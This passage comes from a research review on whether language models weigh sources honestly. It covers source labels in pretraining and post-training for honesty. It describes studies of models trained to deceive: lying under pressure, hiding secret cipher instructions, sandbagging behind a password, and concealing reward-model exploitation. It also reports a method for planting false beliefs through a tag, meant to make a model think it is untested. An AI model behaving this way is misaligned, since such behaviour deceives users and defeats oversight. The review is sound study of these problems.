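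One pair of documents disagreed about whether Colin Powell, the former US secretary of state, wore a yellow shirt or a pink one. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know". When the researchers asked for an explanation, it replied that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, so it could have given the Reuters colour. The scoring counts abstentions as errors, and Gemini abstained on 22 per cent of these questions. It must therefore have given the unreliable site's version very rarely, so the fault is much milder than its 24 per cent error rate suggests.

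Gemini 2.5 Pro made a more serious error in a summary task, where it had a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story about the same invented agency. Its written reasoning began with a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that details from it, such as grant programmes, needed corroboration. The model then wrote in a draft that the agency might give grants for local projects. Its final version named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story, even though the warning was still in its own text a few paragraphs earlier.

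All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately. The researchers partly attribute the gap between those judgments and the models' answers to training on unlabelled text. The newest model in the test dates from spring 2025, and no one seems to have published a later run.

### Confidence in unreliable evidence

A reader can also use a weak source but be less sure of the answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They gave the models questions with various kinds of evidence and asked them to state their confidence in their answers.

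Given science questions without evidence, GPT-4o answered 73 per cent correctly, with an average stated confidence of 92.5 per cent. Correct evidence raised its accuracy to 91.5 per cent and its confidence to 98.6. False evidence lowered its accuracy to 67.5 per cent and its confidence to 87.5, still 20 points above its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also tested "coincidental" evidence, which reaches the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. They conclude that the models failed to treat it as unreliable, but their figures are mixed. Two indirect measures of confidence, based on token probabilities and on repeated answers, rose slightly. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell to 90.2 per cent, a little below its level without evidence, even though its accuracy rose to 88 per cent. The model seems to have discounted the evidence somewhat, at least in the confidence it stated.

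In another test, the evidence always included the right answer but came either from a reputable authority or from an anonymous post. Both models stated higher confidence when it came from the authority. Their accuracy didn't always improve, but there was little reason to expect it to, since both versions included the answer.

A more recent test leaves no doubt about how far the evidence should count. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment on two reasoning models with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The prompt states that an independent predictor has chosen a particular option, and gives the predictor's accuracy, r. When the predictor is wrong, it picks one of the other three options at random. By Bayes' rule, its choice should multiply the odds of that option by:

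r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25 per cent, this equals 1, so a reader should ignore the prediction. At 0 per cent it equals 0, so a reader should rule the option out. Yet in both cases, both models became substantially more likely to choose the predicted option. They also moved further towards it when the stated accuracy was 1 per cent than when it was 5 per cent. Naming an option seems to make the models favour it, whatever the prompt says about the source. A sales page might similarly sway an assistant even when it comes with a warning.

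### Track records in newer models

Some of the newest models do much better when a source's record is explicit. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, on invented disputes. In the main comparison, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which source's account it supported. They then swapped the records and asked again.

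The researchers don't assign a correct answer, but it is easy to work out what a reader should infer. Suppose that only two answers are possible, both are equally likely beforehand, and the sources make their mistakes independently. Taking the records at face value, the odds in favour of the better source are:

(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

That is a probability of about 88 per cent. A reader who has to choose should side with the better source, and should change sides when the records change hands. Zhang and colleagues measure this change as:

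effect of swap = P(B | B's source has the better record) − P(B | A's source has the better record)

An effect of 100 points means the model always followed the better record, and 0 means the records made no difference. The table also shows how much it mattered whether the reports came from separate observations or all went back to the same one, and in what order the text presented them. The order shouldn't matter here. A negative number means only that order pushed the model in the opposite direction.

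| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) | Effect of order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
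| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

These models could all identify the source with the better record almost perfectly, but they differed in how much they used the records when choosing. GPT-6 Sol chose as the calculation recommends. Qwen3.8 27B gave the same answers whichever source had the better record, and Qwen3.5 27B's answers depended more on the order of the text than on the records.

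Two hundred shops repeating the manufacturer's claim about compound X add no evidence for it, while a second independent trial would add a lot. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of messages the same and varied only whether the messages traced back to one observation or two. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points, Qwen3.5 27B's by 58.7 and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. Repeating a single report changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices by only 2.0 points, and passing it through another speaker changed them by 5.7. That is encouraging after the results on repetition in older models, although the prompts included the source of each report, which shops rarely give.

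A model that scores low in the table may still be able to use a record. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three Qwen models with the relevant facts restated at the end of the prompt. For Qwen3.5 27B, the effect of swapping records rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. When they organised the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64.4. Qwen3.6 27B improved to a similar level, but the 9-billion-parameter model stayed below one point throughout. The two larger models therefore had access to the information, but relied on it much more when reminded.

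The scenarios give each source a numerical record, and neither side uses rhetoric. Real pages about compound X give no such record, and the sales page is written much more persuasively than the trial report.

### The same trial with and without spin

Medical abstracts allow a more direct test of how rhetoric affects models, because a writer can describe the same results neutrally or favourably. Researchers use the term "spin" for distorted reporting that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. For example, an abstract may draw a conclusion that the statistics don't support, or extend a result to patients whom the trial didn't include. Trial reports can therefore be persuasive too. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found spin in 47 to 71 per cent of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending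 on the field.

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a neutral version that earlier researchers had made by editing the first. Those researchers also hid the names of the treatments.

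One of the trials compared treatment A with treatment B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The main outcome was the time until the disease got worse. The hazard ratio (the rate of worsening under A divided by the rate under B) was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The disease worsened 8 per cent more slowly under A in this sample, but the data are compatible with anything from 26 per cent more slowly to 14 per cent faster. If the treatments were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 43 per cent of the time. Tumours responded in 17.5 per cent of patients on each treatment.

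The abstract with spin concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B and is an additional option for these patients. The neutral version concludes that A was not more effective. A reader should infer from either one that the trial neither established an advantage for A nor ruled out A being somewhat worse. Both abstracts also report that the responses that occurred lasted longer under A, so a careful reader rating A's likely benefit from 0 to 10 should give nearly the same number after reading either one.

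The two ratings needn't be identical, because the editing changed more than the tone. In this pair, the neutral version adds that the time until treatment failed did not differ significantly, and that slightly more patients had died under A (35.4 per cent against 33.5). A reader could reasonably lower the rating a little because of these facts.

Yun and colleagues report the models' ratings for all 30 pairs combined, not for this pair. Cancer specialists in the earlier study rated the treatments 0.71 points more beneficial after reading the versions with spin, and the gap was larger for all 22 models. Models may use more of the scale than specialists do, which would widen the gap even if rhetoric swayed them no more. But the models also carried the spin into their plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Three models that rated these summaries gave the treatments average scores 2.5 to 4.3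 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

The models could often detect the spin when asked, with an average accuracy of 67 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97 per cent. Even the models that detected spin with more than 80 per cent accuracy were more affected by it than the specialists were. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

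Yun and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect. In one approach, they told the model in the prompt whether the abstract contained spin, based on either the reference labels or the model's own earlier verdict. They report that some prompts can lessen the influence of spin on what models write. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which restating facts already in the prompt increased their influence on the answer.

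## The view that training documents should carry labels

Many models can tell good sources from bad ones when asked, yet still repeat claims from the bad ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman attribute this partly to training on unlabelled text. If they are right, developers could label each document before training, so that a model learns the claim about compound X together with the fact that a shop made the claim.

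*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) argues that people judge what they read partly by its source, while models process all text alike. For example, ordinary training treats web biographies of Apple's Tim Cook the same way as web pages joking that "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

Labels are also harder to imitate than style. Advertisers can copy words such as "placebo" from trial reports but can't publish a sales page at a medical journal's address. They can sometimes buy space on a news site, though, and their sponsored articles then share a site address with its reporting.

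### How a label enters training

Researchers call the method metadata conditioning. Gao and colleagues took the domain from each document's web address and put it on a separate line before the text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model processes the label first, so the label can affect its predictions about the rest of the document.

The developer then has to decide whether the model should also learn to predict the label. Gao and colleagues left it out of the loss:

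L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to N

Here c is the label and N is the number of tokens in the document, excluding the label. The model can use c to predict the text, but the loss doesn't include its predictions of c. When the researchers included the label in the loss in early experiments, benchmark scores fell slightly.

Users don't normally put a web address before their questions, and a model trained only on labelled text does badly without one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a model averaged 50.3 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. They therefore removed the labels for the last 10 per cent of training, a phase they call the cooldown. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues instead left the label empty for a random tenth of the text throughout training, so every checkpoint is usable without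 labels.

When the model is finished, a developer can leave the label out or choose one, and it need not be a real address. This choice matters a great deal for compound X. Suppose that all 900 sales pages carry the label "shop" and all 100 trial reports the label "journal". A model that uses the labels can predict every verdict correctly, but if it treats an unlabelled question as a random page from the same corpus, its answer is still the average:

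P(does | no label) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

P(does | journal) = 0

Labels let the developer ask for the journal's answer, for instance by putting "journal" before every user's question. They don't by themselves correct the answer to a question without a label, but they could improve it if the model came to learn less from shops' text, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned less from definitions with an unreliable tag.

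### How much data labels save

Most research on labelling training documents with metadata has aimed to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus. The model trained with labels averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks, one point more than the model trained without them. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so labels reduced the data needed by a third. Labels also raised the average by 0.2 to 1.1 points in models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and on two other corpora.

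The gains are small, and the researchers trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of one run with different data, the average varied by about 0.1 points, but this doesn't include variation from the first nine tenths. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement in all six comparisons.

Fan and colleagues confirmed part of the result. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and tested them on nine benchmarks. Putting the full web address before each document raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 per cent, and the model matched the unlabelled one after 60 billion tokens. Labelling documents with whole-number quality scores, or with WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format, made no difference. Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the gain.

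However, they could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' result with an unlabelled final phase. Their version of that method scored 46.7 per cent, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models and testing software may explain the discrepancy.

The gain from addresses also appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. With the question alone, it was 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues connect this with Higuchi and colleagues' study of artificial grammars, in which labelled training helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, and could do harm when the prompt was short. This limitation matters for honesty because someone who asks whether compound X works will usually type one sentence.

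A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether more detailed labels would work better. It used two-digit quality scores instead of one-digit ones, and had a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words. It also tried putting the label after the text and keeping it in the loss, so the model had to predict the label from the document. The table gives the average score on the nine benchmarks, which was 46.7 without labels.

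| Label | Before the text (%) | After the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, one digit | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five empty tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | n/a |

Labels placed before the text helped only if they were detailed. Addresses and two-digit scores matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, and free descriptions did so after 80 billion. When the label came after the text, the one-digit score did better than the two-digit one. The researchers suspect that learning to predict the exact score comes at the expense of other skills.

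Labels that are too coarse to speed up training can still be detailed enough to help make a model honest. Separating advertisements from trial reports takes only two categories, and a developer who wants a model to rely on trial reports may not care whether it trains faster. The nine benchmarks don't show whether such labels improve honesty, because none of them measures truthfulness.

### What meaningless labels teach

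Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The label no longer showed that a page came from an encyclopedia, but every page from the same site still had the same string. The average score was 56.7 per cent, the same as with real addresses. Labels giving topics written by a language model scored 56.6 per cent, and labels giving only the ending of the address, such as "org", scored 56.2 per cent.

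The gain therefore seems to come from grouping related documents. It is not evidence that the model has learned how reliable each group is. Pages from one shop share a subject, a tone and many stock phrases, so grouping them helps a model predict their text whether or not the shop's claims are true.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations but don't test which is right. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may organise what it learns better without distinguishing good sources from bad ones. To support the first, they cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that models could memorise more invented biographies when a special token came before them. But the rest of the training text was unrelated to the biographies, so the token marked where the facts were, not which of two conflicting claims to trust.

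Grouping documents by source could still be a step towards judging reliability. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world, every equation carried its writer's name, and the model used a writer's record on three operators to predict the same writer's record on the fourth. Web addresses, even scrambled ones, would similarly show which real pages share a source, so a model could count a vendor's error about magnets against its claim about memory. Gao and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether models do this.

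The last row of the table in the previous section complicates the case for labels. The five empty tokens were the same for every document, so they contained no information about any particular one, yet the average still rose by 0.4 points over three runs. Fan, Hashemi and their co-authors measured how strongly the model drew on each of the five tokens and found different patterns for machine-written documents of low, medium and high quality. A model can apparently sort documents to some extent without labels, as the optimistic view of pretraining predicts, so part of the benefit may not depend on them.

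Labels do seem to help models tell documents apart. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify a document's topic, its quality score and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written it. The probes did better on the models trained with labels than on the model from ordinary training. But models often use sources that they recognise as poor, so better recognition may not be enough.

### Whether labelled models are more truthful

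Gao and colleagues included one test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, among their ten benchmarks. They don't discuss its results separately, but their detailed figures give them for every model. The table shows the scores when the prompt had no label.

| Parameters and corpus | Ten-task average, ordinary (%) | Ten-task average, addresses (%) | TruthfulQA, ordinary (%) | TruthfulQA, addresses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
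| 600 million, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

Addresses raised the TruthfulQA score in all three comparisons at 1.6 billion parameters and lowered it at every other size. The benchmark has only 817 questions, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The 7.5-point gain on C4 is harder to attribute to chance, and it accounts for about two thirds of that model's improvement on the ten-task average. But if labels made models more truthful in general, the gain should persist in the larger models.

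TruthfulQA is also a poor guide for models this small. Among the 1.6-billion-parameter models that trained on the full 160 billion tokens, the highest score, 41.0 per cent, came from the one that trained on labelled text throughout, with no cooldown. That model scored only 28.8 per cent on the science questions in ARC Challenge, against 42.7 per cent for the model with ordinary training. A model seems unlikely to become more truthful while becoming so much worse at science questions.

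Adding a label to the prompt raised truthfulness scores slightly, but training on labelled documents did not increase the gain. When Gao and colleagues put the invented address "www.factcheckfun.com" before the TruthfulQA questions, the score of their 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels rose from 38.5 to 40.1 per cent. The score of the model trained without labels rose from 35.2 to 37.1 per cent, presumably because it had learned from ordinary text what "factcheck" suggests.

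Labels made more difference to general knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, without worked examples, the labelled model scored 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's address, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan. Most of these questions don't involve popular misconceptions, so a higher score could mean the model recognised a quiz and answered in the expected form.

Fan and colleagues' first study gives examples of what else a label can change. They amplified the effect of a label on each next token x with this formula:

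p(x) ∝ p(x | no label) · (p(x | label) / p(x | no label))^γ

If γ is 1, the model makes its ordinary prediction with the label. Larger values exaggerate whatever the label makes more likely. With the label for a personal fashion blog and γ set to 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

A respectable label did not guarantee accuracy either. When Fan and colleagues prompted the model with the address of a medical news site and the words "Paris is known for", it credited the city with the discovery of insulin and X-rays. Those discoveries took place in Toronto and Würzburg, respectively. The label led the model to write about medicine in a confident tone but did not supply the facts. A larger model might have avoided these errors, but it could still present a vendor's claim in a journal's style.

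GPT-4o also rated 50 continuations about health from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Amplifying the label for a health article raised the average from 8.01 to 9.07 in the model trained with labels and left the ordinary model's average about the same. Because the four ratings are combined, the improvement could come from more relevant answers rather than more correct ones.

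A method that predates most of this work reduced some factual errors by marking the topic. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia and put the article's title before every sentence. Training software often cuts articles into pieces, and the title identifies "he" in a piece that begins "He previously served as a U.S. senator."

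Lee and colleagues measured how many of the names, dates and similar items in the model's text were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. Training on articles with titles cut this error rate from 42.1 to 27.6 per cent, while training on the same articles without titles left it almost unchanged at 42.7 per cent. However, the share of the model's passages that Wikipedia clearly supported fell from 10.1 to 8.7 per cent with titles, and it rose only when they also changed the loss to concentrate on the second half of each sentence. A title shows whom or what a sentence is about, but it would not help the model distinguish between two conflicting pages about compound X.

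### The cost of labelling truth

Source labels take almost no extra work, because open corpora already store web addresses. Genre labels need a classifier. Generating the free-form topic descriptions in Gao and colleagues' study took about 1,500 GPU hours, nearly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labeling time depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model being trained, so it would be a much smaller share of the total compute for a large model.

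A more ambitious proposal is to label the claims themselves. Developers would put a marker for "true", "false", "mixed" or "unknown" before each paragraph, and the finished assistant would write every answer after the marker for "true". Unlike a web address, this label would record whether the text is true, which is what users care about.

Somebody would have to check the paragraphs, though. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion web documents left after removing duplicates. At five minutes per document, checking them all would take one person about 400,000 working years. Many documents would take far longer to check. Settling whether compound X improves memory, for example, takes a clinical trial.

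Supporters of the proposal reply that most of the corpus can stay "unknown", because a capable model needs only enough examples to learn what the markers mean. Checking one document in ten thousand would take about 40 working years by the same estimate, which a large company could afford. But the model would then have to judge the unchecked pages from their text alone, using what it learned from the checked ones. It might learn what the checkers meant by "true", or it might learn that pages with that label tend to sound formal and contain many negations. Labeling a small sample therefore leaves open the original question of whether a model can separate truth from plausibility. A classifier trained to extend the labels to the whole corpus would have the same problem.

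### What a tag of facts teaches

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows how readily a model learns to rely on a label, whatever the label contains. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would accept any claim placed in a special tag. Safety researchers could then make the model believe, for instance, that nobody is testing it during a test.

They worked with Qwen3 8B, an existing assistant, and about 10,000 false facts. For each fact, they had language models write documents that assumed it was true. They put the fact in a tag before each document and calculated the loss only on the document, much as Gao and colleagues did with addresses. Some of the documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a warning.

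Sutradhar and Roger then tested the model on false facts from outside the training data. In one test, the tag contained the false claim that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, and the user asked for help with a travel guide to Canada's capital. They counted an answer only if it relied on the false fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the original model gave such answers 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

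The model was less firm when users challenged it, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the experiment used fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Still, the model clearly learned a general rule. Every training document agreed with its tag, so the model learned to treat the tag's contents as true, including claims it would otherwise have rejected. A "true" marker would likewise come to mean whatever the marked documents had in common, so if the people assigning it trusted the vendors, the model would learn to treat the vendors' claims as true.

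One of Sutradhar and Roger's results is more encouraging for supporters of labels. At the learning rate they chose (which sets the size of each training step), the model did not start to assert the false facts when the tag was absent, though it did at two higher rates. A label before the text can therefore keep a false claim from spreading to unlabelled answers, at least under careful training. Developers should not count on this, especially since Mayne and colleagues found that models came to treat claims as true even though their training documents marked them as false.

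### Sentences, sources and the people who decide

Critics object that documents aren't true or false as a whole. The vendor's page, for example, is right about the price and wrong about memory. Labelling every sentence would solve the problem for that page, but it would take much more work and wouldn't help with articles that mislead by selecting facts. Labels of source and genre avoid the problem because they describe the whole document, so "advertisement" is a correct label however many of the page's sentences are accurate.

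Reliable sources also make mistakes. A biology textbook from 1940 would have carried the best available label even though it gave the wrong number of human chromosomes. A good label may even make a source's rare errors more harmful, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tags suggests. With a source label, the model can at least learn that a journal is usually right. If a developer instead labels everything from the journal "true", that includes its errors, and correcting one later means changing the label and training again.

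If the labels are web addresses, nobody has to judge the content during training, but somebody still chooses which address goes before the user's question. If they are ratings of whole sites, the rating organisation judges the content. If they are truth labels, the developer or its contractors would judge millions of claims, including some about politics, religion and competitors' products.

People can disagree about such rulings even when each one looks uncontroversial. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score text, on four collections of true and false statements. Developers use these scores in post-training to decide which outputs to reinforce. The collections were TruthfulQA and three others covering science, facts from Wikipedia and very simple facts about the world. The researchers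 found little political content in any of them and removed what they found.

They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model size and training data, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. This lean was usually stronger in larger models, and it varied by topic. The left-leaning position scored higher on labour unions and renewable energy, and the right-leaning one scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

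Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the lean. A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar lean on one of the four collections, so style may explain that case but probably not the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have written the two sides differently. Some statements may also rest on factual claims, such as those about the climate, and a truthful model ought to score those differently. That explanation works less well for the death penalty, where people disagree largely about values.

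The study shows that labels on uncontroversial facts can change how a model scores unlabelled opinions, and a developer would have to check for this effect. It doesn't show that truth labels would push an assistant to the left, since it tested reward models with at most 6.9 billion parameters rather than models pretrained on labelled text.

Presenting labels as judgements rather than facts is one way to reduce the power of the people who assign them. A label could record that a particular organisation rated a site unreliable on a particular date, and a page could carry ratings from several organisations that disagree. Such a label would remain accurate even if the rating was wrong. The model would have to learn which raters to trust, much as it now learns which pages to trust, but there are far fewer raters than pages, and each would have a long record to learn from.

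## The view that honesty is settled after pretraining

Most people who use a language model use an assistant, which is a base model that developers have trained further with example dialogues and rewards. Some researchers think this later training largely determines how honest the assistant is. On their view, an unlabelled corpus does limited harm, because a model trained on both the vendors' pages and the trial reports probably already has enough information about compound X, and the developers only have to train it to use that information.

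### How a corpus leads to a bad answer

Suppose an assistant tells a user that compound X is "clinically proven" to improve memory. It may have learned the vendors' claim as fact, in which case it is honest but mistaken.

Alternatively, the model may represent the trials' result but answer with the sales claim, because that is what people usually write. Whether this is a failure of honesty depends on whether the model believes what it represents, and an accurate probe isn't enough to show that it does. The evidence is much stronger if the model answers a reworded question correctly, or rejects its own claim when asked to check it.

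The model may also be unsure whether the compound works. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent but writes "clinically proven" because the phrase is common in text about supplements, it expresses more confidence than it has. That is a failure of honesty even if the compound turns out to work. An answer that lists only the facts in the compound's favour is also a failure of honesty if the model has reason to think the overall impression is false.

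The user gets the same sentence in every case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better information can correct a mistaken model, but if the model already has the right information, the remedy is to change how it answers.

### Why post-training might be enough

The general argument is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises it as the view that a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to respond in. Also in 2023, Lin and colleagues found that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples could give a base model much of the behaviour of a fully post-trained one.

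If honesty is partly a style of answering, models should also need little training to learn it. Joshi and colleagues' results with TruthfulQA suggest this, since fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths. Ravfogel and colleagues' results suggest it too, since their probes separated true statements from false ones in a model whose answers had become less accurate.

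### Training on honest dialogue

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far general training in honesty can correct models that lie. They used five settings. Two of them are the multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 got wrong when the user seemed to intend harm, and the model that did badly at mathematics without a password. The other three, also adapted from earlier research, test concealment or lying under pressure:

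- In MASK, an existing benchmark, the prompt gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a role with a motive to lie, such as a campaign worker answering a voter's awkward question.
- A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 follows secret instructions written in a simple cipher, and denies having received any.
- A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 exploits the supposed biases of the models that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and hides that it does so.

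For the training data, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write about 10,000 prompts that instruct an assistant to deceive. One tells a car-repair adviser to play down serious faults. In half of the training dialogues, the user asks the assistant whether it has deceptive instructions, and it admits that it does. In the other half, the assistant has already lied, for example by telling a driver that grinding brakes are nothing to worry about, and it admits the lie when the user asks.

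This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt announcing an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65 per cent. The combination reached about 80 per cent or more on the harmful questions, MASK and the secret instructions, and recovered 58 per cent of the unlocked model's performance in mathematics. The hidden goal was hardest to elicit, with an honesty rate of 36 per cent after fine-tuning and 10 per cent with prompting alone.

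Three of the five models lied because researchers had trained them to, so almost any further training might have undone that. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text, and the honesty data clearly worked better. The honesty data contained no answers to the test questions, so the training must have drawn on what the models already knew.

But the tests only cover cases in which a model probably knows better. For the harmful questions and the mathematics, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 75 per cent of the time without the pressure to fail. This filter would exclude an assistant that has learned only the vendors' claim about compound X. The models also had unusually strong reasons to lie, such as a role or a hidden goal. No setting covers a model that simply repeats what people usually write,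 so the tests don't show that honesty training would help as much in that case.

### How post-training changes the answer

Laubrock's experiments come closer to that case. They compare six open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters before and after post-training, on what a probe can recover from their activations and on the answers they give. Laubrock scores both with a measure from psychology:

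d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the answers are no better than guessing, and a negative d′ means they rank the items the wrong way round. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

In one task, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models separated true from false statements perfectly, for a d′ of 4.54, the highest possible score with 748 pairs. Some models' own answers separated them far less well. The table compares the models' answers on this task with their answers about varied facts, in statements without "not".

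| Model | Negated: answers before | Negated: answers after | Varied facts: probe before | Varied facts: answers before | Varied facts: answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 1.82 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 2.24 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 1.89 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
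| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

The Gemma base models gave less than a third of their probability to the words "True" and "False", so their scores before post-training are unreliable. Apertus and OLMo 2 show the change more clearly. Before post-training, Apertus tended to rate false negated statements as truer than true ones. A probe trained on plain statements made the same error in both base models, which suggests that the models were responding to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers matched the probe's on individual statements. Still, the pattern looks very much like a model that represents the truth but answers with a familiar association, and supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues largely corrected the error.

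Post-training changed much less on the varied facts, where the answers had already been close to what the probes could recover and little unused information was left to draw out. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this. But if the activations contain no sign that compound X fails, making better use of them won't help.

In the other task, post-training made the answers worse. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 641 German texts (chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries). Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages and higher on the rest. The models' answers were mostly close to chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The answers' d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. Gemma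 3 12B's d′ on the textbook summaries dropped from 1.64 to 0.68.

The evidence is too weak to call those answers dishonest. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected vocabulary that no model connected with the question. The result does show that post-training can make a judgment worse while the information for it remains available.

Laubrock also looked for where the change happens by copying activations between versions of each of two models as they processed the same prompt. Halfway through the network, copying the activations for the text to be judged made no difference, but copying those for the question and answer cue after it transferred the change. The base model's processing of the text was therefore mostly good enough by that point, and post-training had changed how the model used the result to answer the question. There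 were exceptions in the lower layers, such as in OLMo 2, where fine-tuning changed how the model represented a negated statement itself.

The direction of the change may depend on what the post-training data covers. OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data has 939,344 conversations, and a pattern search found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test whether coverage matters, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled judgments about who wrote a news article. The labels raised d′ from −0.30 to 4.28 on other articles from the same source, and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries.

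On the chat messages, though, the same correct labels lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58. The features that distinguish AI-written news from human news apparently lead to wrong judgments in chat. Training an assistant to distrust typical supplement advertising might likewise make it worse at judging some other kind of text, and the developer would find out only by testing it on that kind of text.

### Facts that a model withholds

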